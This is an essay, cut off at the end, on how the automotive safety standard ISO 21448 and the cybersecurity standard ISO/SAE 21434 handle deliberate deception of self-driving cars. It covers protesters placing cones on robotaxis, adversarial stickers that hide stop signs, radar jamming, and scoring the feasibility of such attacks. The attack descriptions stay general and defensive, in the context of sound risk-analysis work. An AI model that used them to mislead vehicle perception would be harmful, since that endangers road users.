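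Under the narrow meaning, a bystander can commit neither misuse nor feature abuse, because a bystander isn't using the vehicle. The standard still covers the cone, because the table has another row for the vehicle's surroundings, and the first example in that row is "other users". A person who places a cone on the hood would be part of the surroundings, like a person who steps into the road.

An engineer therefore has to choose one meaning of "use" and apply it to both "misuse" and "abuse". If a protester is too remote from the car to misuse it, the protester is also too remote to abuse it. The narrow meaning is better supported by the draft's example and by ordinary English, and it keeps coning in scope. Under the wide meaning, a pedestrian who walks out in front of a robotaxi, knowing that it will brake, abuses the car by deliberately exploiting its caution. Few engineers would call this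 feature abuse and leave it out of the safety analysis.

### Is it enough that an act is predictable?

The comparison with pedestrians is the best argument for counting pranks as foreseeable misuse. Jaywalking is often deliberate and against the rules, but a car that could not cope with it would be unsafe in any city. Coning had become similarly easy to predict by July 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes a video in which the group tells viewers to find a cone because "they're everywhere" and says that "anyone can do it". According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy, the medical device safety standard ISO 14971 uses the test of "readily predictable human behaviour". Coning surely passes that test, since the group publicly invited people to do it and explained how.

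Manufacturers cannot foresee every hostile act, but a SOTIF team can cover many pranks in advance by analyzing the condition in front of the sensor, regardless of how it got there. Few people in 2020 would have predicted that activists would put cones on taxis, but anyone could have predicted that something, such as a branch or a plastic bag, would end up on a hood. Likewise, a team that has asked how a camera-only car would handle a flat picture with convincing depth doesn't need to think of a cartoon tunnel.

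Predictability alone is too broad a test for foreseeable misuse, though. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports the arrest of a man who allegedly attacked a Waymo on 11 July 2026. More such attacks are predictable, but a dented door does not result from a functional insufficiency. The Johner Institute also lists sabotage as an example of "abnormal use" of medical devices, a category separate from foreseeable misuse. Hospitals can predict some sabotage too, so standards writers in that field evidently did not consider predictability sufficient.

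Under ISO 21448, the act also has to expose an insufficiency that leads to hazardous behaviour. This is clear for the Tesla, which drove into a solid wall, but less clear for a coned taxi, because stopping is often the safe thing to do. Stopping can be a *minimal risk condition*, the standard's term for a state that reduces the risk when the car cannot complete its trip. If an empty taxi halts at the kerb because of a cone, it may have behaved as its designers intended, and the result is a nuisance but not a SOTIF hazard.

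A taxi that halts in front of a fire station, however, can delay emergency crews. San Francisco's police and fire departments told NPR of 55 incidents in six months in which self-driving cars got in the way of rescue operations. Protesters did not necessarily cause any of these, but a cone that stops a car in the wrong place could have the same effect. The passenger trapped among vandals was also at risk because the car did not move. The vandalism itself is outside ISO 21448, but the standard covers gaps in a specification, such as a failure to define what a taxi should do when people surround it.

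### What changes when incidents repeat?

After a few dozen conings, an operator can no longer claim that the scenario is unknown. If coning is hazardous, it now belongs in area 2, and the team has to reduce the risk.

Repetition does not make the act any less deliberate. If a trick counts as a cybersecurity threat, ISO 21448 excludes it however common it becomes. Repeated incidents can still make the trick a foreseeable condition as well as an attack.

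The exclusion probably does not apply to cones. The late draft excluded only "attacks exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities", which ISO later replaced with the vaguer "cybersecurity threats". If the committee meant roughly the same thing by both, an act that exploits no security vulnerability stays in scope. But the committee may have changed the wording because it wanted a wider exclusion, so the draft is only modest evidence for this reading.

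Repeated incidents also let engineers estimate a frequency, but they should use it with care. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Waymo's fleet covers about 4 million miles a week. Over roughly 12 weeks, 30 episodes work out at one per 1.6 million miles. That average doesn't represent the rate in any one city, because all 30 happened in Denver. The police link the reported ones to a single man, so the rate could fall to almost zero if he stops, or rise in every city at once if his method becomes popular. The San Francisco protests, similarly, peaked around a regulator's decision. A validation target based on last year's conings would be a poor guide to next year's, so the team has to test directly what the car does when somebody places a cone.

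### Why cars cannot simply ignore cones

Waymo has also had trouble with cars that were not cautious enough, which complicates the obvious remedy of making them less cautious. In May 2026, one of its taxis drove into a construction zone on Highway 101 with a passenger inside. The passenger said it "went through the cones" and then sped up (ABC7 Los Angeles, *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026). That November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to suspend all freeway service after a car failed to recognise a highway patrol blockade (Barmann, *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, 2026). The department's response was much harsher than anything that followed the cone protests, which gives operators a strong reason to keep their cars cautious.

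Software that better distinguishes genuine cones and signs from misleading ones could solve part of the problem. No road crew marks a closure by putting a cone on a car's hood, so the software could treat that case separately. A car could also check whether a stop sign is on a post, although it would still have to obey signs held by school crossing guards. The Denver cones are harder to distinguish because they stand on the road where a road crew would put them, and only the context shows that there are no roadworks.

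A remote employee who sees the camera images could recognise the prank and tell the car to reverse. ISO 21448 includes remote assistance in its scope when it can lead to safety hazards, so the team would also have to analyse this remedy. One hazard is that an employee who has dismissed twenty fake closures in a month could easily dismiss a real one.

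## What happens when one sticker goes through both risk methods?

A SOTIF team estimates how often a deception happens, while a security team estimates how hard it is to carry out. The two teams can therefore reach very different answers about the risk of the same sticker.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 Level 4 taxis, which drive without a supervising human, in one city. A side street there has a stop sign where it meets a main road with traffic at 70 km/h. Somebody puts a sticker with a printed pattern on the sign, and the taxis' software no longer detects the sign. The taxis have no map of stop signs, so a taxi that misses this one drives onto the main road without stopping. All figures about the fleet, the traffic and the stickers in this example are invented, but the formulas and point scales are real.

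### How many missed signs are acceptable?

For the SOTIF team, the sticker is a triggering condition, the software's trouble with it is a functional insufficiency, and driving on is the hazardous behaviour. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) emphasise that omissions, where the vehicle fails to act, make up an important share of hazardous behaviours. They also point out that ISO 21448 adds a fourth factor, *occurrence*, to the severity, exposure and controllability of ISO 26262. Occurrence is the probability of encountering a triggering condition while the function operates. The standard describes it in a note but does not formally define it.

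The team starts from the harm it will accept. Suppose human drivers in similar cities cause one injury collision per 50 million km by running stop signs, and the company promises to do no worse. Most missed signs injure nobody. Suppose crossing traffic is close enough to matter in 10% of cases, nobody manages to avoid the collision in half of those, and 40% of the collisions cause an injury. Then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, so one missed sign in 50 leads to an injury. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, ISO 21448 lets the team divide the accepted rate of harm by this probability to get an accepted rate of the behaviour:

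(1 per 50 million km) / 0.02 = 1 missed stop sign per million km.

The team can't reserve this whole allowance for stickers, because the taxis will also miss signs in snow, in glare and behind parked lorries. If the team reserves a tenth for stickers, the permitted rate *r* is one missed sign per 10 million km.

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, the team must drive a distance of about 3/*r* without a miss, according to the Poisson formula for error-free test drives. Here that is 30 million km without a sticker causing a missed sign. If a sticker causes a miss at kilometre 29 million, the test fails. Betschinske and colleagues note that the team may not then extend the drive, because that would raise the chance of an unsafe car passing. The team could decide in advance to tolerate one miss, but the distance would then rise to about 4.74/*r*, or 47 million km.

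### Counting stickers and testing them separately

An annex to ISO 21448 describes an easier way to estimate the rate of a hazardous behaviour, as do Betschinske and colleagues. The team can separately estimate the frequency of the trigger and the probability of the behaviour when the trigger is present, then multiply the two.

Suppose test cars drive 200,000 km and pass 20 stop signs with stickers on them, mostly band logos and political slogans. Twenty is a small sample, so the team uses an upper bound. With 97.5% confidence, the true average for that distance is below 31, or 1.55 per 10,000 km. Dividing the permitted rate by this frequency gives

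(1/10,000,000) / (1.55/10,000) ≈ 0.00065.

A taxi may therefore miss about one stickered sign in 1,550. Showing this with 97.5% confidence takes about 5,700 approaches to stickered signs without a miss. Each of the two estimates has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 95% confidence. The team can make these approaches on a test track with a collection of typical stickers, which is far cheaper than driving 30 million km.

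If the taxis pass, the calculation is sound for band logos and slogans, provided that the stickers on the test track resemble those in the city.

### When somebody chooses the pattern and the place

The sticker at the junction has a pattern computed by an algorithm to hide stop signs. Suppose it works in 90% of approaches. Most published patterns did worse than that on production cars, although two of them hid the sign from one model every time. If 40 taxis pass the junction each day and the sticker stays up for three days, 108 of 120 taxis miss the sign. The fleet drives 60 million km a year, so its allowance for stickers is six missed signs a year, and the 108 misses use up 18 years of that allowance.

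The estimate fails partly because the team measured the miss rate with ordinary stickers, which reveals little about the miss rate for a pattern that somebody optimised to be missed. Applying a rate measured under one condition to another needs evidence even when both conditions are natural. The lidar paper *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) reviews earlier work on performance targets and finds none that examines whether a target met under one condition is also met under another.

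The choice of junction also undermines the injury estimate. One injury per 50 missed signs was an average over all junctions, many of them quiet. An attacker can pick a junction with fast traffic and a hedge that blocks the view. If one missed sign in five causes an injury there, the chance of at least one injury within the first ten misses is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, compared with 18% at an average junction.

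The frequency is the hardest part to fix. The 108 misses all follow from one person's decision, so the 3/*r* rule does not apply to them. If nobody has put a computed sticker on the route, a test drive of 30 million km would give the same result for a car that such stickers always fool as for one that they never fool.

Insurers routinely estimate the frequency of deliberate acts. The rate of car theft, for example, is fairly predictable because many thieves act separately and insurers have decades of claims to learn from. But nobody has a comparable record for computed stickers, which could spread as suddenly as the cone protests did.

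The SOTIF team can still use half of its method. ISO lists injecting potential triggering conditions as a way to test a system, so the team could assume that the sticker is there and measure how often the taxi misses the sign with the worst pattern its testers can produce. That would be good evidence about the car, but the team would have no obvious threshold for the result, because the permitted one miss in 1,550 came from dividing by the frequency that it has just dropped.

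### The same sticker as an attack

A security team that accepts the broad reading of ISO/SAE 21434 can treat the sticker as an attack. In the damage scenario, the taxi enters the main road and another car hits it. In the threat scenario, a printed pattern changes the output of the sign-recognition software and so compromises the software's integrity. The standard defines *attack feasibility* as how easy it is to carry out the attack successfully, regardless of how often anyone tries it.

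The team rates the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe. A collision at 70 km/h could kill somebody, so the safety impact is severe. This method can handle an attacker who chooses the junction, because the team rates a specific scenario rather than an average over the city.

The standard's annex gives an example scale for rating attack feasibility, and *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reprints it. The team adds up points for five factors, and a higher total means a harder attack.

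| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time to find the weakness, then develop and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity (access to the target) | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
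| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low. An example matrix then combines feasibility with impact into a risk value from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest):

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
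| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sticker's risk value depends on who the attacker is. The points below are illustrative judgements. The window of opportunity is "easy" in every row, because the sign stands unguarded on a public street but a neighbour might notice someone tampering with it.

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk |
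|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who develops the first working pattern and needs professional printing equipment | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 28 | Very low | 2 |
| The same researcher with a cheap colour printer | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low | 3 |
| Expert who adapts a published recipe to this taxi with the help of a supplier's documents | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 14 | Medium | 4 |
| Anyone who prints a finished pattern from the internet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High | 5 |

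### What a recipe or a printer changes

The cheap printer saves the researcher four points, just enough to raise the risk value from 2 to 3. A published recipe makes a bigger difference because it reduces both the time and the expertise needed. With a finished file that works on this taxi, the attacker needs neither, and the risk value reaches its maximum even though the taxi has not changed.

The time estimate affects the result disproportionately. The scale assigns 4 points for up to a month and 17 for up to six months, a difference larger than the whole range for equipment. If the team thinks the researcher in the first row would need four weeks rather than six, the total drops from 28 to 15 and the risk value rises from 2 to 4. A team probably cannot estimate the duration of somebody else's research project that precisely.

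Breier and Hou found the same effect in attacks on the chips in cars. One attack uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a control unit's check of its software. It scores 27 points for the first attacker and 11 for a follower who has the published procedure, so its feasibility rises from very low to high. Smart card security evaluators rate the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not. Breier and Hou recommend rating the follower's effort, because a procedure is likely to reach others during a car's service life, which can be well over a decade.

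Their reasoning fits stickers even better, because a follower needs no laboratory and can copy a file for free. The main reservation is that a pattern computed for one car may fail on another. Followers would then have to adapt it, as in the third row, which would lower the risk value from 5 to 4.

The choice of scale can matter as much as the choice of attacker. The annex also offers a simpler method based only on how the attacker reaches the target. It rates attacks over a network as high and physical attacks as very low. A third method uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which multiplies four weights:

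*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*,

for the attack vector, its complexity, the privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to take part. Breier and Hou calculate that *E* cannot exceed 0.91 for a physical attack, even when the other three weights are as favourable to the attacker as possible. Everything up to 1.05 counts as very low. If the team classifies the sticker as a physical attack, both methods therefore give the finished pattern file a risk value of 2, while the point scale gives it 5.

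Putting a sticker on a sign isn't physical access to the car, but the other categories (network, adjacent and local access) describe ways into a computer and fit even less well. The standard does not prescribe any of the three methods, so a company could choose the one that gives the most convenient result and still conform. The point scale is better for stickers because its score at least depends on whether an attacker must do research to design the sticker or can download a finished design.

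Published ratings vary as well. The camera survey *SoK* gives the original Robust Physical Perturbations sticker attack a risk value of only 2, mainly because it requires several experts and full knowledge of the model. Full knowledge adds 11 points on the survey's version of the scale. Subtracting 11 moves any total in the low band to the high band, so a version of the attack that worked equally well without inside knowledge would move up two levels. The survey gives a 5 to some projected-image attacks that do not require such knowledge.

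The survey also adapted the scale by leaving out elapsed time and measuring the window of opportunity by the distance between the attacker's equipment and the car. These choices are sensible for comparing published experiments, but for a sticker, what matters is how long someone can work at the sign undisturbed, which has little to do with distance from the car. Breier and Hou cite industry criticism that analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently. They also cite work by Schröder and Breier on machine-learning models in automated driving, which concluded that a single value cannot express the attacker's effort.

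### Why not just steal the sign?

Anyone who wants taxis to drive through the junction without stopping could unscrew the stop sign instead. That takes a spanner and a few minutes, and it also affects human drivers. A manufacturer might therefore argue that the sticker adds no risk worth treating.

Breier and Hou provide a way to test this argument. They say one attack path *dominates* another if it can cause at least the same damage and is no harder in any of the five factors. Because the standard suggests giving a threat scenario the rating of its easiest path, a dominated path cannot raise the risk. Stealing the sign is rated about as easy as printing a finished pattern, so if both cause the same damage, theft dominates the sticker. The manufacturer cannot prevent the theft because it does not control the sign.

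The damage is probably not the same, though. People notice a missing sign and report it, whereas a sticker that looks like ordinary graffiti may stay up for weeks. The sticker can also mislead taxis while other traffic behaves normally, so drivers on the main road have no warning. Stealing a sign, like swapping one, may not belong in the vehicle's threat analysis. The comparison does show that a high feasibility rating does not mean an attack is likely. Signs have always been easy to steal, yet most stop signs are still in place. The point scale leaves out motive and the fear of getting caught.

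### Controls that do nothing for a camera

According to Breier and Hou, much of the protection the industry has developed for cars works at the level of the internal network. Control units authenticate their messages, so an intruder cannot forge a braking command without the secret key. Encryption prevents an intruder from reading data in transit. *Secure boot* makes a control unit check that its software comes from the manufacturer before running it.

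None of these measures protects against the sticker. The image comes from the taxi's own camera, so it passes authentication. Encryption would protect the image of the stickered sign on its way to the software that misreads it, and secure boot would confirm that this software is the manufacturer's own. A monitor that looks for suspicious network traffic would find only normal messages.

Authentication would help against an attacker who inserts false images between the camera and the computer. *SoK* gives such an attack the lowest risk value, 1, because it requires several experts with specially built equipment within 10 cm of the connection. A team that relied on familiar controls could protect the camera well against this very difficult attack but fail to address the easy sticker attack.

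The usual remedy for deception is a change to the sensing or the recognition. *SoK* describes a different deception, a laser aimed at the camera from just below a stop sign ten metres away. The software missed the sign until the researchers switched on the camera's high-dynamic-range mode, which records very bright and very dark areas in the same picture. It then detected the sign with a confidence of 0.99. Manufacturers use this mode to cope with difficult light, so a feature that a safety team might request for low sun also worked as a security control.

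Possible defenses against stickers include training the software on adversarial patterns and checking its output against a map. Authentication could become useful if the signpost transmitted a signed message that the car could verify. *SoK* notes that researchers have barely explored the security benefit of combining camera images with digital signals from the roadside. A city would first have to fit its signs with transmitters, and cars would still need to obey signs without them.

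### One remedy with two results

Suppose the company adds a map that contains 99% of the city's stop signs. A taxi now drives through only if the camera misses the sign and the map lacks it. If gaps in the map have nothing to do with where people put stickers, the SOTIF team's estimated rate falls by a factor of 100.

The security rating hardly changes. An attacker with a finished pattern has to find a sign missing from the map, perhaps one the city has just put up. Even if the team raises the window of opportunity from "easy" to "difficult" and adds three points for restricted knowledge of the map, the total is 13, which still counts as high feasibility, so the risk value stays at 5.

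Both results are reasonable. The map prevents nearly all the accidents that ordinary stickers would cause, but an attacker needs to find only one gap in it. A security team would therefore care less about average coverage than about how quickly new signs enter the map and what taxis do on streets where the map is out of date.

Better training also affects the two methods' results differently. If it reduces the computed sticker's success from 90% to 10%, the expected number of missed signs falls to a ninth. But four taxis a day still drive through the chosen junction, so the attacker only has to wait a little longer, and the feasibility rating would probably not change. Breier and Hou likewise treat the reliability of chip attacks as something that affects the elapsed time.

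The company therefore cannot rank its problems by comparing the two methods' outputs. A risk value of 5 for the sticker does not mean that it will hurt more people than snow. The sticker may never appear, while snow comes every winter and has no risk value on this scale. A manager with money for one remedy has to weigh a rate per kilometre against a score for how easy the attack is, and neither method provides a way to convert between them.

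### Both methods applied to neural networks

Pavlitska and colleagues combined their threat analysis of camera perception with a safety analysis. They used one description of the system for both and examined five limitations of neural networks. For each limitation, they looked for hazards with HARA and for threats with TARA. The table gives one of their threats for each limitation.

| Limitation | Threat | Feasibility | Risk |
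|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | An object unlike the training data makes the network fail | Medium | High |
| Efficiency | Fast-changing scenes slow perception down | Medium | Medium |
| Explainability | An attacker's misclassification stays hidden because nobody can trace the decision | Medium | Medium |
| Plausibility | An object that makes no sense in the scene causes a wrong driving decision | Low | Medium |
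| Robustness | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium | High |

The sticker has a high impact because it could cause a crash, and medium feasibility because the attacker needs to get physically close. A specially made object in the scene, the other example of an adversarial input in front of the camera, also has medium feasibility and high risk. Only generalisation and robustness produced high risks. The proposed treatments are adversarial training and greater physical robustness for the sticker, and robust training and detection for the object, none of which involve cryptography.

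These ratings are hard to compare with the 2 that *SoK* gave the sticker on a sign, although they look stricter. The stickers do different things, and Pavlitska and colleagues used "high", "medium" and "low" instead of the point scale. They justify the medium rating by proximity alone, whereas expertise and inside knowledge counted heavily in the survey. They acknowledge that they judged the risk levels subjectively, without incident data or a panel of experts. Their study is better evidence that the two analyses can share a system description than that any particular rating is correct.

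The safety half of the study follows ISO 26262, not the SOTIF process, so it has no acceptance criterion or validation target and does not need an estimate of how often stickers appear. Exposure in ISO 26262 refers to the driving situation, such as approaching a junction with crossing traffic, which taxis do every day. Pavlitska and colleagues assign the worst controllability class to misclassification caused by adversarial inputs because a car at Level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on.

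By the same method, the missed stop sign in the taxi example would probably have the highest severity, high exposure and poor controllability. That combination gives ASIL D, the strictest of the *automotive safety integrity levels* that ISO 26262 uses to set how rigorously engineers must guard against malfunctions. The classification would rightly mark sign recognition as critical. But the measures it requires address broken hardware and programming errors, and the taxi that misses the stickered sign has neither.

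## Does the hazard fall between the two processes?

If someone puts a sticker computed to mislead vehicles on a stop sign, nobody may be responsible for the hazard if the safety team treats it as a security problem and the security team treats it as a perception performance problem. The wording of the standards allows this, but that doesn't prove it happens. Some researchers say that attacks on sensors fall between the standards, while guidance from public agencies treats them as part of automotive cybersecurity. Both could be right, because a company can formally accept responsibility for these attacks without assigning the work to anyone able to do it.

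### The claim that neither standard covers sensor attacks

Koichi Shimizu and colleagues, most of them at Mitsubishi Electric, conclude in *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* that the safety of automated vehicles under sensor attack remains unaddressed. They write that the SOTIF document considers the limits of sensors but leaves security out of scope. In their view, ISO/SAE 21434 covers security during development but not specific threats such as sensor attacks.

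They wrote in March 2021, when the only SOTIF document was the 2019 specification and ISO/SAE 21434 was still a draft. Their point about SOTIF still holds, because ISO also excluded cybersecurity threats from SOTIF in 2022. But the point about ISO/SAE 21434 is weaker, because the threat analysis it requires can include sensor attacks.

The claim that ISO/SAE 21434 gives a team little help with such attacks is easier to defend. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) cites an analysis by Macher and colleagues, who found that the standard leaves a gap because it is abstract. An engineer who follows the standard learns how to rate an attack path, but not how to search for a pattern that fools a particular neural network, or when to stop searching.

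The safety side has a similar problem. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), ISO 21448 generally assumes that losses will come mainly from crashes caused by sensor limits, deficient vehicle behaviour or gaps in the specification. A team working from this assumption has little reason to consider that somebody might look for those limits on purpose.

### Adding attacks to a safety analysis

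Shimizu and colleagues try to close the gap from the safety side. As an example, they analyse a car whose automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras and lidar. Their method, *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), suits SOTIF because it looks for hazards in the way parts interact, even if no part has failed.

The team began with five safety constraints. One requires the car to brake within a set time when the nearest object ahead comes within a set distance. The team then asked how each command could break a constraint. A brake command can be dangerous if it is given when it shouldn't be, is not given at all, or has the wrong timing or duration. The team found 21 such unsafe control actions, 14 of them related to emergency braking. It then used prompts such as missing or delayed feedback to work out possible causes, which led to 15 hazard scenarios. In one, a sensor failure stops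 emergency braking from working.

To add an attacker to this analysis, the team collected published attacks on the three kinds of sensor and sorted them into 11 types by the event each attack causes. It then linked these events to the causes of the hazard scenarios, which produced 102 attack scenarios. In one, a printed patch stops the camera software from detecting a pedestrian, and in another, a jammer stops the radar from doing so.

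The patch is a scene deception, while the jammer interferes with the measurement. Both appear under the same hazard, and nobody has to decide whether the patch compromised the integrity of anything. A safety team could also list glare under that hazard.

### What the simulation can show

The team also built a prototype simulator that supports 278 variations of the driving situations in Japanese and European new-car safety tests. The published results cover only one situation, in which a pedestrian walks out from behind stationary vehicles while the car approaches at 25 km/h and a jammer transmits from a fixed point ahead.

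When the car relied on radar alone, a stronger or closer jammer made a crash more likely, an expected result that served as a check on the simulator. With the jammer 30 metres away and as powerful as the car's own radar, the radar detected the pedestrian only at a distance close to zero, too late to stop. This happens because an echo travels out and back, so its strength falls with the fourth power of distance, whereas the jammer's signal travels one way and falls only with the square.

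When the researchers added the camera's detections, the car stopped safely, but nobody was attacking the camera. The result shows that a second sensor helps against an attacker who can disturb only one. The team did not report a test with a jammer and a printed patch together.

The last experiment tested object tracking. To filter out false detections, the software accepts an object only after detecting it in at least *M* of *N* successive measurements. With a 2-out-of-2 rule, the car crashed less often under jamming than with a 9-out-of-12 rule, but it sometimes braked too soon.

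Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that measurements are independent, jamming reduces the chance of detecting the pedestrian to 50% per measurement, and a false object appears in 10% of measurements. The table gives the chance that a single set of *N* measurements confirms the object.

| Rule | Real pedestrian under jamming | False object |
|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 2 | 25% | 1% |
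| 9 out of 12 | 7% | About 1 in 6 million |

The stricter rule also takes longer. With ten measurements per second, nine detections take 0.9 seconds, during which a car at 25 km/h travels more than six metres. A SOTIF team concerned only about false braking might choose 9 out of 12 and unknowingly make jamming easier. A security team might not review the setting, because it looks like an ordinary choice about perception.

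Simulation is well suited to finding such conflicts early and comparing designs under identical conditions. It cannot show how often anyone will jam a radar, and it does not determine how strong a jammer the car must withstand. The results also depend on how realistic the radar and attack models are. In these experiments, a run counted as safe unless the car hit the pedestrian, so a near miss would have passed.

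The study therefore shows that engineers can analyse attacks with safety methods, but not that manufacturers fail to do so. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* suggests also using attack methods in safety tests. Some computed patterns can mislead a perception system on many different images, and the review proposes using them to simulate bad weather and sensor failures. They could reveal weaknesses that a winter test drive would miss. But an optimised pattern may not resemble anything the weather produces, so passing such a test would not replace driving in snow.

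### The reply from the cybersecurity side

A defender of the standards can answer that responsibility for the hazard is already assigned. ISO's table of causes assigns attacks on vehicle security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434, so a safety engineer who excludes them is passing them to a named process. It is reasonable for ISO/SAE 21434 not to list sensor attacks, because the standard is technology-neutral. According to ISO/SAE, it should help engineers keep up with "evolving attack methods", and a fixed list would soon be out of date. A competent threat analysis of a car that steers by camera and lidar would include both sensors anyway.

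Public guidance supports this expectation. In *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) advises manufacturers to consider satellite-navigation spoofing, modified road signs, jammed or spoofed lidar and radar, blinded cameras, and inputs that cause false positives in machine learning. The draft had "or" before the last item, but NHTSA changed it to "and" after a road-freight trade association objected that a manufacturer might pick just one. The guidance is voluntary, but it puts altered road signs and spoofed lidar under the same heading.

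European agencies have taken the same view. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) produced *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Hamon and colleagues, 2021). One of the study's five attack scenarios is an altered traffic sign or lane marking, and another is the jamming and spoofing of sensors and satellite navigation.

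The study also includes an experiment in which a small change to a stored image of a "keep right" sign, of the kind a sticker would make, caused the software to read "priority road". Dede and colleagues say that this impairs the system's integrity, which is the broad reading of ISO/SAE 21434. A defender of the narrow reading could reply that the stored image itself lost its integrity. However, the experiment was meant to represent a physical sticker, and Dede and colleagues draw the same conclusion about stickers.

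The two documents are good evidence of what public bodies expect of manufacturers, but they do not settle what the standard means. Neither analyses the definitions of threat scenario and cybersecurity property, and the European study carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the Commission's policy. The reply is convincing for spoofed lidar even without these documents, because the measurement is false on either reading, but it works for the sticker only if the company's security team accepts the broad reading.

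### One requirement for rain and attacks

A German project by the Federal Office for Information Security, the supplier ZF and the testing company TÜVIT avoided the question of which process owns the hazard by writing a single requirement for natural and deliberate causes. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (2023), Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues say that neither the safety standards nor the security standards contain specific guidelines for AI-based systems, and they propose 50 requirements. One of these is that performance must stay within an allowed worst-case error, where the worst case can be bad weather, poor lighting or an adversarial attack.

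A neural network that classifies German traffic signs was tested against a required accuracy of 90%. It reached about 79% in simulated heavy rain and about 21% under a digital attack, so it failed both tests.

These figures are weak evidence about production cars. Developers often add altered copies of the training images to make a network more robust, but the researchers did not. They added the rain with software, and the attack changed stored images. They acknowledge that attacks on real signs are a larger threat and more important to test.

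The requirement is more useful than the results. A tester can apply it without estimating how often people deceive cars, and it gives the SOTIF team a threshold that its method cannot supply for a deliberate sticker. But a single 90% threshold may not suit both rain and attacks. Errors in rain might be spread over many kinds of sign, whereas the same average under attack could mean that the network always misreads one kind of sign in ten, and an attacker would choose that kind. The researchers leave it to experts in each application to justify the threshold.

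Other work also links natural malfunctions and attacks. JRC's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022) discusses them separately but traces both to biased data and poor generalisation, and calls for vehicle tests to address both. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that safety and security are more closely linked for AI because it processes all the inputs the environment presents. On this view, testing for the sticker matters more than which standard covers it.

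### From discovery to sign-off

Suppose an outside researcher tells a carmaker that a sticker on a stop sign can keep one of its car models from detecting the sign. The report will probably go to the security team, because researchers usually report such findings as vulnerabilities. That team can repeat the experiment and rate the risk, but it probably can't fix the weakness. For altered signs, Dede and colleagues recommend measures such as a more robust perception model and redundant sensors. The people who can retrain the model or change how the car combines its sensors work on the perception team.

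Most carmakers buy their electronic control units from suppliers, so they may not have the training data or be able to change the model. Both standards cover shared development, but separately. A carmaker may therefore have one agreement with its camera supplier on SOTIF and another on cybersecurity. If the SOTIF agreement specifies recognition rates in rain and snow, and the cybersecurity agreement specifies authenticated messages and secure updates, neither requires protection against stickers.

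NHTSA does not offer a model for dividing this work. In response to comments on the draft, it said the guidance was not meant to suggest how companies should distribute responsibilities, and that contracts may cover many of these matters.

Even a willing perception team has a reason to hesitate before retraining the model. Retraining could make it worse at reading ordinary signs, so the SOTIF team has to repeat part of its analysis and possibly its test drives. If that team has excluded the sticker from its analysis on the grounds that it is a cybersecurity threat, it does this extra work without strengthening its own safety argument. The retraining benefits the security team, which may not control the budget.

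At sign-off, each team has to account only for its own risks. The safety team might write "deliberate sign alteration: see cybersecurity" in its file, while the security team writes "sign misclassification without data manipulation: see SOTIF" in its own. Each entry is a defensible description of that team's scope, but a manager who reads only one would assume that the other team had done the work.

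Better communication could prevent this, but the standards connect the disciplines unevenly. According to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems*, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 covers cybersecurity only at its interface with functional safety. ISO/SAE 21434 requires communication with related disciplines and gives functional safety, but not SOTIF, as an example. According to ISO's contents list for ISO 21448, the heading of the clause on related disciplines names quality management, systems engineering and functional safety.

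Functional safety is therefore the common contact between SOTIF and cybersecurity, but it is poorly suited to passing on a concern about stickers, because nothing in the car is broken. This isn't a problem in companies where the same people handle functional safety and SOTIF. In other companies, somebody has to set up a direct link between SOTIF and cybersecurity, which none of the three standards clearly specifies.

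*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) says that safety and security have often had separate regulation, standards, culture and engineering, and that this separation is no longer feasible. NHTSA recommends direct communication channels and an independent voice for cybersecurity within the safety design process. It also suggests making a senior officer accountable for product cybersecurity and giving them the necessary staff and authority. To deal with the sticker, that officer would need authority over the perception team's priorities. Dede and colleagues propose teams that combine experts in vehicles, machine learning and cybersecurity. Such teams would also help find misleading patterns, because a network security tester may not know how to compute one and a perception engineer may never think to look for one.

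### When nobody knows whether it was deliberate

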